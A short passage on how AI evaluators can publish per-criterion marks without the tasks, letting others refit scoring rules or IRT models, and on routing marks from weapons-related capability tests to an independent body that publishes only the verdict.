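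Evaluators can often publish the marks without the tasks. A table of ones and zeros, with a code number for each criterion, reveals little about the answers. Others can still use it to change the weights, the rule or the cut score and to fit an IRT model. They cannot use it to check whether the criteria are correct, so evaluators should also release some tasks once they stop using them. In a test of weapons-related skills, even the marks could reveal which steps a model helps with most. Those marks should go to the independent body, which can recalculate the verdict and publish only the result.
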